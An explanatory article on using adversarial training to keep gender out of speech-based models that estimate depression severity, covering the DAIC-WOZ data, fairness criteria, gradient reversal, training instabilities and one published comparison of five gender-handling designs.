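# Adversarial training to remove gender and other protected attributes from clinical prediction models, and its effect on predicted depression severity

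## Why would a model that estimates depression be kept from using gender?

A protected attribute is a personal characteristic, such as gender, ethnicity or age, on which a model should not unfairly depend. Adversarial training is used to remove information about such an attribute from a neural network's internal features. The network trains against a second network that learns to predict the attribute from those features. Researchers have applied this method to clinical prediction models, which estimate a patient's condition or prospects from medical data. Some of these models estimate how depressed a person is from a recording of their speech. For these models, the protected attribute is usually gender, which the speech datasets label only as male or female.

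A model can estimate depression from a recording because depression shows in behaviour. *Automatic Depression Assessment using Machine Learning* (Song, Huo and colleagues, 2025) collects clinical findings that depressed people tend to speak slowly, with long pauses and a narrow range of pitch. Their faces also show less positive emotion, they avoid eye contact, and they say "I" and "me" more often than other people. An interview with a psychologist is slow and expensive, and its result depends partly on the psychologist. A model that detected the same signs from a recording would be cheap and repeatable.

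### The questionnaire behind the score

These models usually predict a score on the PHQ-8, a self-report scale with eight questions. People rate how often, over the past two weeks, they have been bothered by low mood, loss of interest, poor sleep, tiredness, changes in appetite, guilt or low self-worth, trouble concentrating, and slowed or restless movement. Each answer is scored from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so totals range from 0 to 24. Totals of 10 to 14 indicate moderate symptoms, 15 to 19 moderately severe ones, and 20 or more severe ones. The usual cut-off for depression is 10. Compared with semi-structured diagnostic interviews, that cut-off correctly identifies 86% of people with major depression and correctly rules it out in 86% of people without it, according to a meta-analysis cited in *Trends in depressive symptoms in Germany's adult population 2008–2023* (Walther,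 Junker and colleagues, 2025).

When a paper in this field describes a participant as depressed, it normally means that the participant's own answers added up to at least 10, which is not a diagnosis. *The PHQ-8 as a measure of current depression in the general population* (Kroenke et al., 2009) analysed a telephone survey of 198,678 Americans. Of the 17,040 who scored 10 or more, 49.7% met the scale's own criteria for major depressive disorder and another 23.9% met those for some other depressive disorder. If men under-report their symptoms, as *A Hypothesis of Gender Differences in Self-Reporting Symptom of Depression* proposes, the labels also understate men's symptoms.

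Predicting the score itself is severity estimation. Predicting only which side of the cut-off a person falls on is detection.

### The recordings

The standard research dataset is DAIC-WOZ, part of a collection that Gratch, Artstein and colleagues (2014) introduced in *The Distress Analysis Interview Corpus of human and computer interviews*. Participants talked to Ellie, a virtual interviewer on a television screen. WOZ stands for "Wizard of Oz", because a researcher in another room controlled her. The interviews lasted 7 to 35 minutes, according to *Gender Bias in Depression Detection Using Audio Features* (Bailey and Plumbley, 2020).

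The 189 sessions cover 102 men and 87 women. The public release contains the audio and transcripts. To protect participants, it replaces the video with measurements taken from it: the positions of 68 points on the face, head angle, gaze direction and facial muscle movements. The official split assigns 107 interviews to training, 35 to validation (for tuning a model and comparing versions of it) and 47 to testing. The organisers of a 2016 competition kept the test labels secret, which is why much early work reports results on the validation interviews.

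An extended version, E-DAIC, has 275 interviews and about 73.6 hours of recordings, and labels each participant for post-traumatic stress disorder as well as depression. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Domain Adversarial Training for Mitigating Gender Bias in Speech-based Mental Health Detection*. Both sets are tiny by machine learning standards.

### From a recording to a number

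In *Gender-aware Estimation of Depression Severity Level in a Multimodal Setting*, Qureshi, Dias and colleagues built a network that uses nearly all the data in DAIC-WOZ. Four of its seven inputs come from the video measurements and two from the audio, including the formants, which are the resonances of the vocal tract. The seventh is the transcript, with each sentence converted into 512 numbers by an existing language model.

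Each stream is a long series of measurements over time. A recurrent network reads the series step by step, carrying a running summary forward, and ends with one list of numbers per stream. Another layer brings the seven lists, h₁ to h₇, to a common length of 128. The network then adds them together with weights that sum to one:

Z = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + α₇h₇

The network computes the weights from the lists and usually gives the transcript a high weight. The part that produces Z is the *encoder*, and Z is the *representation*. A small final network turns Z into a predicted PHQ-8 score. Simpler models use only the sound, but they also have an encoder and a final network.

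Training repeatedly compares the predicted score with the true one and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error. The procedure does not distinguish symptoms of depression from any other pattern that lowers the error.

Four measures of performance recur in this research:

- Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared misses, so one miss of 10 points counts as much as a hundred misses of 1 point.
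- Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of a miss, in PHQ-8 points.
- F1 applies to detection and runs from 0 to 1. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged people who are depressed) and recall (the share of depressed people whom the model flags). Many papers also compute it for the non-depressed class and average the two.
- AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen depressed person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without depression. A coin toss achieves 0.5.

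### How gender becomes a shortcut

Listeners can tell a speaker's gender from the voice, mostly by its pitch. Kim and colleagues name pitch and fundamental frequency among the acoustic differences between male and female speakers, and Song and colleagues list changes in both as signs of depression. An encoder that measures pitch to detect depression therefore also picks up gender.

Gender, in turn, predicts the label. Women are diagnosed with depression about twice as often as men. The gap can be narrower on symptom questionnaires. Brody and Hughes (2025), in *Depression Prevalence in Adolescents and Adults*, found that 16.0% of females and 10.1% of males in the United States scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9, which is the PHQ-8 plus a question about suicidal thoughts. Depression is far more common in DAIC-WOZ than in the general population, but the ratio of the female rate to the male rate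 is almost the same as in Brody and Hughes's figures. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference*, merged the training and validation interviews and counted 24 depressed participants among 63 women (38.1%) and 19 among 79 men (24.1%).

*Shortcut learning* occurs when a network relies on something that accompanies the right answer in its training data but is not what the task is about. It is more likely with a small dataset. The signs of depression are faint and vary from person to person, so 142 people supply few examples of each, whereas gender is audible in almost every second of speech. A network that detected only gender could still do better than predicting the same score for everyone, by predicting the women's average for every woman and the men's average for every man. According to Hu and colleagues, models that take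 this shortcut tend to over-diagnose women and are worse at recognising depression in men.

The published counts of depressed and non-depressed men and women are enough to calculate how well gender alone predicts depression. The calculation gives the AUROC of a rule that ranks every woman as more likely to be depressed than every man.

| Data | Women depressed | Men depressed | AUROC of gender alone |
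|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ, training | 17 of 44 (39%) | 14 of 63 (22%) | 0.60 |
| DAIC-WOZ, validation | 7 of 19 (37%) | 5 of 16 (31%) | 0.53 |
| DAIC-WOZ, both combined | 24 of 63 (38%) | 19 of 79 (24%) | 0.58 |
| DAIC-WOZ, test | 7 of 24 (29%) | 7 of 23 (30%) | 0.49 |
| E-DAIC, test (speech segments) | 316 of 429 (74%) | 308 of 1,638 (19%) | 0.71 |

On the DAIC-WOZ test interviews, the rule does no better than chance. Hu and colleagues therefore regard that test set as a good detector of bias, because a model should lose any advantage it gained from gender during training but keep what it learned about symptoms. A lower score alone doesn't prove that a model relied on gender, since networks trained on few people usually do worse on new people for many reasons. The model must also flag too many women and too few men. The test set includes only 14 depressed people, so two or three of them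 can change the result noticeably.

Kim and colleagues cut the E-DAIC interviews into segments of roughly ten seconds. In their test set, nearly three quarters of the women's segments come from depressed speakers, compared with less than a fifth of the men's. Using gender would therefore raise a model's score on these segments, so a good score is weaker evidence that the model recognises depression.

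Depression rates do differ between men and women, so Hu and colleagues seem to go too far in calling the link between gender and depression spurious. Wherever that difference holds, a model that uses gender will on average be somewhat more accurate, and Qureshi and colleagues built one version of their network that takes the participant's gender as an extra input. The better argument for keeping gender out is that a clinician who wants to know how depressed one particular man is gains little from an estimate lowered because of the rate among other men. The rates also vary widely. The share of women who are depressed ranges from 29% to 74% across the rows of the table, so a correction learned on one sample can be badly wrong on the next.

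### Bailey and Plumbley's experiment

Bailey and Plumbley say that nobody working on DAIC-WOZ had explicitly acknowledged its gender imbalance before their 2020 paper. They set out to measure how the imbalance affected DepAudioNet, a well-known model that another group had published in 2016. DepAudioNet detects depression from sound alone. Its input is a mel-spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the voice has in each of 40 frequency bands over time. The original code was not available, so they rebuilt the network from its description and got slightly better results than the original paper.

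They then trained one version of it on the ordinary training data and another on a balanced subset. The subset had 14 recordings each of depressed women, non-depressed women, depressed men and non-depressed men, because only 14 depressed men were available. In the balanced data, gender carries no information about who is depressed. They evaluated both versions on the same 35 validation interviews.

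Balancing lowered the average F1 by about 14%, from 0.627 to 0.539 under one training schedule and from 0.634 to 0.549 under another. F1 fell most for depressed women, from 0.619 to 0.397 and from 0.641 to 0.449. For depressed men it was already low, at about 0.28, and changed little, ending at 0.264 under one schedule and 0.324 under the other. This suggests that some of the network's apparent ability to detect depression in women came from recognising that they were women.

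A smaller training set could also have lowered the scores, but probably not by this much. DepAudioNet's training procedure already discards non-depressed recordings until the two classes are equal, which would leave 62 of the 107 recordings, only six more than the 56 in the balanced set. The size of the validation set is a more serious worry, because it contains only seven depressed women and five depressed men, so each of those F1 scores depends on very few people.

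Bailey and Plumbley suspected that the mel-spectrogram emphasises pitch and the shape of the vocal tract. Either could act as a *proxy* for gender, meaning a separate feature that correlates with it. So they repeated the experiment with a network that takes the raw sound wave. Balancing hurt this network less. With one filtering layer the average F1 rose slightly (0.604 to 0.609, and 0.619 to 0.641), and with two it fell (0.648 to 0.617, and 0.658 to 0.630). F1 on depressed men rose in all four comparisons, once from 0.267 to 0.598, while F1 on depressed women fell in all four. They concluded that raw audio may be more robust to gender bias, but noted that they had tested one dataset and one architecture. The sound wave contains all the information in the mel-spectrogram, including pitch, so any advantage must come from what the network extracts rather than from a lack of gender information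 in the input.

### Three meanings of fair

F1 by gender shows that a model works better for one group, but it does not settle what fair treatment would be. Researchers use several criteria, and these can conflict. Suppose a clinic runs a detection model on 20 women and 20 men, all invented:

| | Patients | Depressed | Depressed and flagged | Not depressed but flagged | All flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
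| Women | 20 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Men | 20 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

*Demographic parity* requires equal rates of positive predictions across groups, or P(R = 1 | A = a) = P(R = 1 | A = b), where R is the prediction and A is the protected attribute. The clinic's model fails this test because it flags 45% of the women and 35% of the men. Hu and colleagues compare these rates as a ratio, which they call disparate impact. The ratio is 1.29 for this clinic and would be 1 under parity.

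*Equalized odds* requires equal error rates across groups. The model meets this requirement because in both groups it correctly identifies 75% of the depressed patients and wrongly flags 25% of the others.

*Calibration by group* requires that people with the same score be equally likely to be depressed, whichever group they belong to. Bailey and Plumbley call this sufficiency and write it as P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = b), where Y is the true label. The model fails this criterion too, because six of the nine women it flags are depressed (67%), but only three of the seven men it flags are (43%).

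The conflict does not come from an unlucky choice of numbers. Write p for a group's base rate (the share of the group that has the condition), s for the share of depressed people the model catches, and f for the share of other people it wrongly flags. The proportion of flagged people who are depressed is then

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

If s and f are the same for women and men, this proportion is higher in whichever group has the higher base rate, unless the model detects no cases of depression or never raises a false alarm. The clinic could reach demographic parity by flagging two more men, but if neither were depressed, the false-alarm rate among men would rise from 25% to 37.5%.

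The same criteria also apply to severity estimation. Demographic parity requires predicted PHQ-8 scores to have the same distribution for women as for men. Equalized odds requires this only among people with the same true score. Calibration requires that women and men with a predicted score of 12 each have an average true score of 12.

### Why deleting the gender column does nothing

Withholding the gender label, the simplest remedy, may not stop a model from using gender. Other columns in a table of patient records may still reveal gender after the gender column is removed, and a voice recording has no such column to remove. DepAudioNet never received the gender label, yet balancing the genders still changed its results.

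Filtering pitch out of the recordings would not solve the problem either, because the resonances of the vocal tract would still indicate the speaker's gender. Filtering would also remove flattened pitch, one of the better-known signs of depression. Balancing the training data leaves each recording intact but discards many of them, and the dataset is already small. The remaining option is to keep the recordings whole and change the network, training its encoder so that the numbers it produces no longer show whether the speaker was a woman or a man.

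## How does adversarial training discourage a network from encoding gender?

Adversarial training adds another network, the *adversary*, to a depression model. Like the clinical predictor (the small final network), the adversary receives the representation Z, but it predicts the speaker's gender. Its performance indicates how much Z reveals about gender, and training adjusts the encoder so that the adversary performs worse. Researchers discard the adversary after training, so the model needs gender labels for its training recordings but not for new patients.

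### One training step

Training works through the recordings in small batches. Kim and colleagues use eight speech segments at a time. Each batch goes through the same steps:

1. The encoder turns every segment into a representation, which in Kim and colleagues' models is a list of 768 numbers.
2. The clinical predictor uses the representation to estimate depression. The adversary uses it to estimate the probability that the speaker is a woman.
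3. The program compares both outputs with the true labels and calculates a loss for each, meaning a number that grows with the error. The adversary's loss is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct gender. A probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30.
4. The program works backwards through the networks to find the *gradient* for every weight, which is the rate at which a loss rises as that weight increases.
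5. The predictor's weights move in the direction that lowers the clinical loss, and the adversary's weights move in the direction that lowers the adversary's loss.
6. The encoder's weights move in a direction that lowers the clinical loss and raises the adversary's loss, with a compromise where these two aims conflict.

The adversary has to keep learning throughout training. If it were fixed, the encoder could make it classify every woman as a man and every man as a woman, but Z would still encode gender perfectly. An adversary that continued to learn would soon reverse its answers, so training can settle only when the adversary can do no better than guess from Z.

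### The objective and its sign

Write L_Y for the clinical loss and L_A for the adversary's loss. The adversary minimises L_A. The encoder and the clinical predictor minimise

L_Y − λL_A

The adversarial weight λ sets how much hiding gender matters relative to predicting well. At λ = 0, the encoder trains as if there were no adversary. The solution is a saddle point, where neither the encoder nor the adversary can improve its objective by changing only its own weights.

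Standard software trains all the networks at once by minimising a single total loss. Minimising L_Y − λL_A would train the adversary to predict gender badly, while minimising L_Y + λL_A would train the encoder to reveal gender. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) solved this problem in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* by placing a *gradient reversal layer* between the encoder and the adversary. The layer passes Z to the adversary unchanged when the program calculates its predictions. When the program works backwards to update the networks, the layer multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ before it reaches the encoder. The software can then minimise L_Y + L_A and still train the adversary to predict gender and the encoder to hide it.

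For this reason many papers print a plus sign. Kim and colleagues write the total as L_Y + λL_A and explain separately that a negative constant multiplies the gradient. *EMO-Debias* (Lin, Chou and colleagues, 2025), which compares ways to reduce gender bias in speech emotion recognition, uses a minus sign in the same kind of objective. A plus sign can also come from a different definition of the loss. In *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, Edwards and Storkey (2015) define the loss as the negative of the usual cross-entropy, so they add the term where others subtract it. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) follows their convention.

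The position of λ also varies. Ganin and Lempitsky apply it only to the gradient that reaches the encoder. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) multiply that gradient by −1 and put λ in front of the adversary's whole loss, so a small λ also shrinks the adversary's own steps. In *How To Build Competitive Multi-gender Speech Translation Models*, Gaido, Fucci and colleagues (2023) trained a speech translation model against a gender adversary, multiplying the adversary's loss by 0.5 and setting λ to 10 in the reversal layer, so the effective weight on the encoder was 5. The same λ may therefore have quite different effects in different papers.

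### One update by hand

Suppose that a single weight in the encoder controls how strongly Z reflects pitch. On one batch, the clinical gradient for this weight is −0.10 and the adversary's gradient is −0.30. Both are negative, so encoding more pitch would improve the estimate of depression and also the guess at gender. The update rule is

change = −(learning rate) × (clinical gradient − λ × adversary's gradient)

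With a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.5, the change is −0.1 × (−0.10 + 0.15) = −0.005, so the weight falls and Z encodes slightly less information about pitch. With λ = 0.2, the change is −0.1 × (−0.10 + 0.06) = +0.004, so the weight rises despite the adversary. The two terms cancel at λ = 0.10/0.30 = 1/3.

| λ | Combined gradient | Change in the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | +0.010 |
| 0.2 | −0.04 | +0.004 |
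| 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +0.05 | −0.005 |
| 1 | +0.20 | −0.020 |

If a programmer forgot to reverse the adversary's gradient and left λ at 0.5, the gradients would add up to −0.25 and the weight would rise by 0.025, two and a half times as much as in ordinary training. The network would then encode gender more strongly than if it had no adversary.

The update doesn't depend on why pitch helps the clinical predictor. The gradient is −0.10 whether pitch helps because depression flattens it or because women in the training data are more often depressed. For a given λ, whether the weight rises or falls depends only on the ratio of the two gradients. Pause length, for example, might have the same clinical gradient of −0.10 but an adversary's gradient of only −0.01, so its weight would rise for any λ below 10.

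### From domain adaptation to fairness

Edwards and Storkey trace adversarial learning to 1991 work by Jürgen Schmidhuber, who trained a representation so that no number in it could be predicted from the others. The approach became popular after 2014, when Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces artificial images and a second learns to distinguish them from real ones.

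Ganin and Lempitsky were working on domain adaptation rather than fairness. Domain adaptation means making a model trained on one kind of data work on another kind that has no labels. Their adversary predicted which of the two datasets an image came from. In one experiment, a network trained on handwritten digits with plain backgrounds had to read digits blended with patches of colour photographs. Its accuracy on the blended digits was 57.5% without the adversary and 81.5% with it, while a network trained on labelled blended digits reached 98.9%. The method failed when the second dataset was photographs of house numbers, which look very different from handwritten digits.

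Ganin and colleagues supplied the theory a year later. Roughly, a model's error on the new domain is at most its error on the old one, plus a measure of how easily a classifier can tell the two domains apart, plus terms that depend on the amount of data and on whether any single classifier could do well in both domains. The adversary estimates how easily the domains can be told apart, and the encoder learns to make them harder to distinguish.

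Edwards and Storkey used groups of people instead of domains. They tested the method on census records, where they hid gender from a model that predicted income, and on about 100,000 American hospital records, where they hid whether a patient was white from a model that predicted readmission. For most weightings of accuracy against demographic parity, it gave a better compromise than an earlier method that sorted people into clusters. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A survey of recent methods for addressing AI fairness and bias*, listed adversarial learning among the main ways to reduce bias in biomedical models. In 2025, Kim and colleagues applied the original form of the idea to speech-based detection of depression, treating women and men as two domains.

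Ganin and Lempitsky used an adversary to improve accuracy in a second domain where they had no labels. The analogy to gender is limited because DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC have depression labels for both genders, so a model can learn from women and men directly. The theory therefore gives no strong reason to expect that hiding gender will improve predictions.

### What the adversary receives

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, attached the adversary to the model's output instead of its representation. This adversary receives one number per person, such as the predicted probability of depression. If it can't predict gender from that number, the predictions satisfy demographic parity. The representation Z may still encode gender, as long as the final network doesn't use it.

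In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) argued for giving the adversary the representation, Z, instead of the model's output. An adversary with access to Z can do everything an adversary on the output can do, and more, so it provides a stricter test. This matters most when someone reuses the encoder. Madras and colleagues used insurance and medical records from more than 60,000 patients to train encoders to hide whether a patient was over 70. They then froze the encoders and trained ordinary classifiers on the representations to predict ten medical conditions. The encoder trained with an adversary on the representation gave the smallest gap in error rates between the age groups for seven of the ten conditions. Using an adversary on the output gave results similar to penalizing the gap directly, with no adversary. A developer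 who wants only one depression score from one model has less reason to prefer an adversary on the representation.

The adversary may also receive the true label. In the DAIC-WOZ training interviews, 17 of the 31 depressed participants are women (55%), compared with 27 of the 76 others (36%). Even a representation that perfectly captured only depression would therefore help an adversary predict gender, and the encoder could lower its objective by encoding depression less accurately. If the adversary already has the label, Z helps it only by revealing more about gender than the label does, so the encoder no longer benefits from encoding depression less accurately. Giving the adversary the label thus changes the encoder's aim from *marginal invariance*, in which Z has the same distribution for women as for men, to *class-conditional invariance*, in which this holds among people with the same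 true label. The corresponding fairness criteria are demographic parity and equalized odds, respectively.

Zhang and colleagues gave their adversary the label in a test on census data, where the model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The gap between women's and men's false positive rates shrank from 6.7 percentage points to 0.5, and the gap between their false negative rates shrank from 8.3 to 1.1. Overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. Much of the narrowing came from extra errors, as the false positive rate among women rose from 2.5% to 6.5% and the share of high-earning men the model missed rose from 36.7% to 43.5%.

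Other designs use several adversaries. Lin and colleagues include a version with three, plus a penalty that grows when the adversaries' internal features overlap. Without the penalty, all three might rely on pitch and overlook other signs of gender. *Deep Concept Removal* (Klochkov, Ton and colleagues, 2023) places adversarial classifiers at several depths of the network, because a late layer can appear free of the unwanted feature while earlier layers still mix it with useful ones. The method was tested on images of digits with striped backgrounds, where the angle of the stripes indicated the digit, and the stripes were removed for the final test. In one network, the middle layers were much wider than the last hidden layer. With an adversary at the last hidden layer only, this network classified 84% of the plain digits correctly. Adding an adversary at the widest layer raised this to about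 98%.

### Taking turns, and raising λ gradually

Gradient reversal updates all the networks at once. Edwards and Storkey instead alternated, updating the adversary on one batch and the other networks on the next. They found it sometimes helped to skip the adversary's update when its accuracy was above about 90%, and the encoder's update when the adversary's accuracy was below about 60%.

Alternation allows extra updates to the adversary but adds a setting to choose. *Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017) describes a related adversarial method that originally took three steps per batch. A version with gradient reversal needed only one and performed about as well at labelling the parts of street scenes and similar images. Ganin and Lempitsky describe another substitute for reversal, in which the encoder minimises the adversary's loss with the group labels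 swapped. This can give the encoder a stronger signal early in training, when the adversary easily tells the groups apart, but they found no significant improvement.

Most implementations start with a small λ. A new adversary guesses at random, and its gradients are noise. Ganin and Lempitsky used the schedule

λ = 2 / (1 + e^(−10p)) − 1

where p runs from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end. It gives 0 at the start, 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 at the halfway point. If the gradients in the worked example stayed the same, the weight for pitch would rise during the first 7% of training and fall after that.

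Kim and colleagues raised λ from 0.0096 to 1 over 200 training steps. If a step is one batch of eight, their 7,073 training segments make about 884 steps per pass, so λ would stay at its full value for over 99% of their 50 passes. Zhang and colleagues instead raised the weight throughout training, setting it to the square root of the step number while shrinking the learning rate. Before they did this, their models often ended up closer to demographic parity than to the equalized odds they wanted.

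### When the target is a score

The same method can estimate a PHQ-8 score instead of a yes-or-no diagnosis. Researchers replace the clinical loss with the squared error and leave the gender adversary unchanged, but this changes the balance between the two losses. A prediction that is off by 5 points has a squared error of 25, whereas the adversary's loss is about 0.69 when it gives each gender a probability of 50%. If the researchers first divide all scores by 24 to put them on a 0-to-1 scale, the same prediction has a squared error of only 0.043. A value of λ that works for detection, or for scores on one scale, may therefore not work for scores on another.

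Giving the adversary the true label also becomes harder. With two classes, the adversary needs to learn only two sets of odds, but the PHQ-8 has 25 possible scores. The 107 training interviews in DAIC-WOZ include, on average, about two women and two or three men per score. That is too few to learn the odds for each score separately, so the adversary has to assume that they change smoothly from one score to the next.

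Zhang and colleagues show that their guarantees extend to continuous targets, but these are only as strong as the adversary. For example, an adversary might be able to classify gender only by a single dividing line on the predicted score, with higher scores labelled "woman". It would have nothing to learn once women and men had the same average prediction, even if the men's predictions were spread much more widely, with more very low and very high scores. Zhang and colleagues left open whether a simple adversary is enough for continuous outputs.

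### What a perfect solution would guarantee

Madras and colleagues prove that the best possible adversary's score limits how unfair any yes-or-no classifier that uses Z can be. An adversary's score is the share of women it identifies correctly plus the share of men it identifies correctly, minus 1. Guessing scores 0 and perfect identification scores 1. In the invented clinic, the model flags 45% of women and 35% of men. An adversary could copy the model, answering "woman" for everyone it flags and "man" for everyone else. It would be right about 45% of the women and 65% of the men, so it would score 0.45 + 0.65 − 1 = 0.10, which equals the gap between the two flagging rates. The best adversary scores at least this much, so the gap can't be larger than its score. If the best adversary scores 0, no classifier built on Z can flag women and men at different rates, even if someone else trains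 it to predict something different.

*Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models* (2019) contains a similar theorem for demographic parity. According to the paper, this kind of guarantee does not extend in the same way to equalized odds, which depends on what a classifier predicts. Madras and colleagues give the adversary the true label in their version for equalized odds, so their guarantee holds only for that label.

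An adversary's loss shows how close it is to guessing gender without using Z. The DAIC-WOZ training set has 44 women and 63 men, so an adversary that ignored Z and always gave a 41% probability of "woman" would have an average loss of 0.677. If the best possible adversary can't get below that figure, Z contains no information about gender.

This applies to the population, and a dataset is only a sample of it. Edwards and Storkey cite a bound on how far the separation between two groups in a sample can understate the true separation. For an adversary that draws a straight boundary through a representation of 128 numbers, with 44 people of each gender, the bound is about 3.6 at 95% confidence. The separation cannot exceed 2, so the bound guarantees nothing with so few people, although bounds of this kind are very cautious.

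### Why training falls short

The proofs assume an optimal adversary, but adversaries are seldom optimal in practice. Ganin and colleagues require that the adversary be able to represent every function the clinical predictor can. If the adversary is simpler, the predictor may use traces of gender that the adversary cannot detect. An adversary that is too strong also causes problems, because one that is nearly always right gives the encoder very weak gradients. Edwards and Storkey regard the balance between too weak and too strong an adversary as the key difficulty.

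Unequal group sizes can weaken an adversary too. When most speakers are men, it can get a fairly low cross-entropy by assigning "man" the higher probability for every speaker. Madras and colleagues average the adversary's errors within each group first, so both groups count equally. Gaido and colleagues, whose speech data was 70% male, weighted errors on women by 1.4 and errors on men by 0.8.

Even a capable adversary may never reach a balance with the encoder. Consider a model with two weights, where w is how strongly the encoder represents pitch and u is how strongly the adversary reads high pitch as "woman". Let the adversary's loss be −uw, leave out the clinical loss, and set λ to 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step adds 0.1w to u and subtracts 0.1u from w. The solution is w = u = 0, where Z carries no pitch. But each step multiplies u² + w² by 1.01, so the weights slowly spiral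 away from the solution, completing a turn about every 63 steps. For half of each turn, w is negative and the encoder represents pitch with its sign reversed, which reveals gender just as well. The clinical loss and a shrinking learning rate can damp such cycles in a real network, but they are not guaranteed to. Zhang and colleagues' proof of what happens at convergence assumes a loss with a simple curved shape, which they acknowledge neural networks rarely have.

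Adversarial training can be unstable in practice. Zhang and colleagues call the method "hard to get right and often touchy", since badly chosen settings quickly make training diverge. Gaido and colleagues could add a gender adversary to an existing speech translation model, but when they trained one from scratch, it diverged unless λ was so small that the adversary had a negligible effect. *Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS* (2020), on speech synthesis, notes that one outlier recording can produce a gradient large enough to destabilise learning, and describes capping the adversary's gradient as a remedy. If training oscillates, researchers may happen to stop it when the adversary is doing badly, so results from a single run are hard to trust.

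An encoder can also defeat its adversary without removing gender. If the adversary can only split a feature's values at a single point, the encoder could place men's values in the middle and women's at both ends. No single split would separate them, but a slightly more flexible classifier would. Klochkov and colleagues found a simpler way for an encoder to do this in their own method, which penalises the size of the weights that a linear classifier needs to detect the unwanted feature. Multiplying the representation by a large constant shrinks those weights without removing any information, so they normalised the representation to prevent this. Madras and colleagues trained a new network on their finished representations, and it still predicted the age group correctly 76% of the time, slightly more than the 74% it would have achieved by always choosing the larger group.

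At the other extreme, the encoder may remove all information about the person. Edwards and Storkey point out that a representation that is the same for everyone, or is random noise, defeats any adversary. The clinical loss is supposed to prevent this, but it may not be strong enough when λ is large and the signs of depression are faint. The model would then give every person about the same PHQ-8 score, close to the average. These predictions would satisfy demographic parity but be useless to a clinician.

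Ganin and Lempitsky found that adaptation tended to succeed when the main task's error on held-out data was low and the adversary's error was high. The low task error rules out a collapsed encoder, but the adversary's error could be high just because the adversary is weak, even if Z still encodes gender.

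## Has it made estimates of depression severity more accurate?

Kim and colleagues used a gender adversary in a model that detects depression, but only one published experiment appears to have used one in a model that predicts the PHQ-8 score itself. In 2021, Qureshi and colleagues compared five networks on the DAIC-WOZ dataset, one of which had an adversary. The adversarial network made smaller errors than a network with no gender information, but larger squared errors than a network that received each person's gender as an input. The adversarial network also processes women and men through separate branches, so its results are weak evidence of what happens when a model stops using gender.

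### Five ways of handling gender

All five networks use the same seven inputs, one of which is a set of voice measurements from a program called COVAREP. For each design, Qureshi and colleagues first trained a separate encoder on each input to predict the PHQ-8 score, and then combined the seven. The designs differ in how the encoders treat gender:

- *No gender.* The encoders receive only the recordings.
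- *Gender as an input.* A 0 or 1 for the participant's gender joins the output of the recurrent network inside the encoder.
- *Gender predicted.* Each encoder has to predict gender as well as the PHQ-8 score, and training minimises a weighted average of the two losses. This is the reverse of adversarial training, because the encoder benefits from revealing gender.
- *Shared-and-private.* Estimating depression in men and estimating it in women become two separate tasks. Each encoder contains three recurrent networks. One processes everybody, one processes only men and one processes only women.
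- *Adversarial shared-and-private.* This design adds an adversary to the shared network, and a penalty that keeps the shared and private networks from learning the same features.

The last two designs assume that some signs of depression are common to men and women and others are not. The shared network can learn the common signs from everyone, which helps when the training set is so small. But in the plain version, the shared network can also pick up signs that apply only to women, and the women's network can duplicate what the shared one does. The adversary and the penalty are meant to prevent this.

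### Inside the adversarial network

Suppose the input is a woman's eye gaze during the interview. The encoder handles it as follows:

1. The gaze measurements go into the shared network and the women's network. The men's network plays no part.
2. The shared network's output goes to the adversary, which predicts whether the person is a man or a woman. The shared network learns to make this prediction fail.
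3. The program compares the outputs of the shared network and the women's network, and adds a penalty if they overlap.
4. A small network calculates two weights that sum to one and uses them to average the two outputs.
5. Layers that serve only women turn the average into a PHQ-8 score.

The penalty is

L_diff = ‖HᵀS‖₁ / (m × n)

H contains the private network's output and S contains the shared network's, each with one row per moment in the recording and one column per feature. Each entry of HᵀS is the product of one private feature and one shared feature, summed over all moments. The penalty is the average size of these m × n entries.

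For example, if a private feature and a shared feature both take the values 1, 2 and 1 at three moments, their entry is 1 + 4 + 1 = 6. If the private feature takes the values 1, 0 and −1, the entry is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 and adds no penalty. Gender does not appear in the formula, so the penalty discourages duplication whether or not the duplicated feature reveals gender. The networks can also reduce the penalty by making all their outputs smaller. Klochkov and colleagues had to close a similar loophole in their own method.

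### The results

The table gives the mean squared error for each input and design. The last row gives the mean absolute error for the combined inputs. Lower values are better for both measures.

| Input | No gender | Gender as an input | Gender predicted | Shared-and-private | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVAREP voice measurements | 44.98 | 44.59 | 43.05 | 43.70 | 44.13 |
| Formants | 43.11 | 42.21 | 42.29 | 42.53 | 41.96 |
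| Facial muscle movements | 42.32 | 41.97 | 41.06 | 41.90 | 41.97 |
| Eye gaze | 47.26 | 47.04 | 46.05 | 48.01 | 44.41 |
| Facial landmarks | 52.82 | 50.72 | 52.45 | 47.16 | 45.13 |
| Head pose | 48.99 | 47.31 | 46.92 | 46.56 | 44.29 |
| Transcript | 23.82 | 23.28 | 23.12 | 24.12 | 24.02 |
| All seven combined | 24.12 | 20.06 | 20.56 | 21.01 | 22.25 |
| All seven combined (MAE) | 3.74 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.51 | 3.49 |

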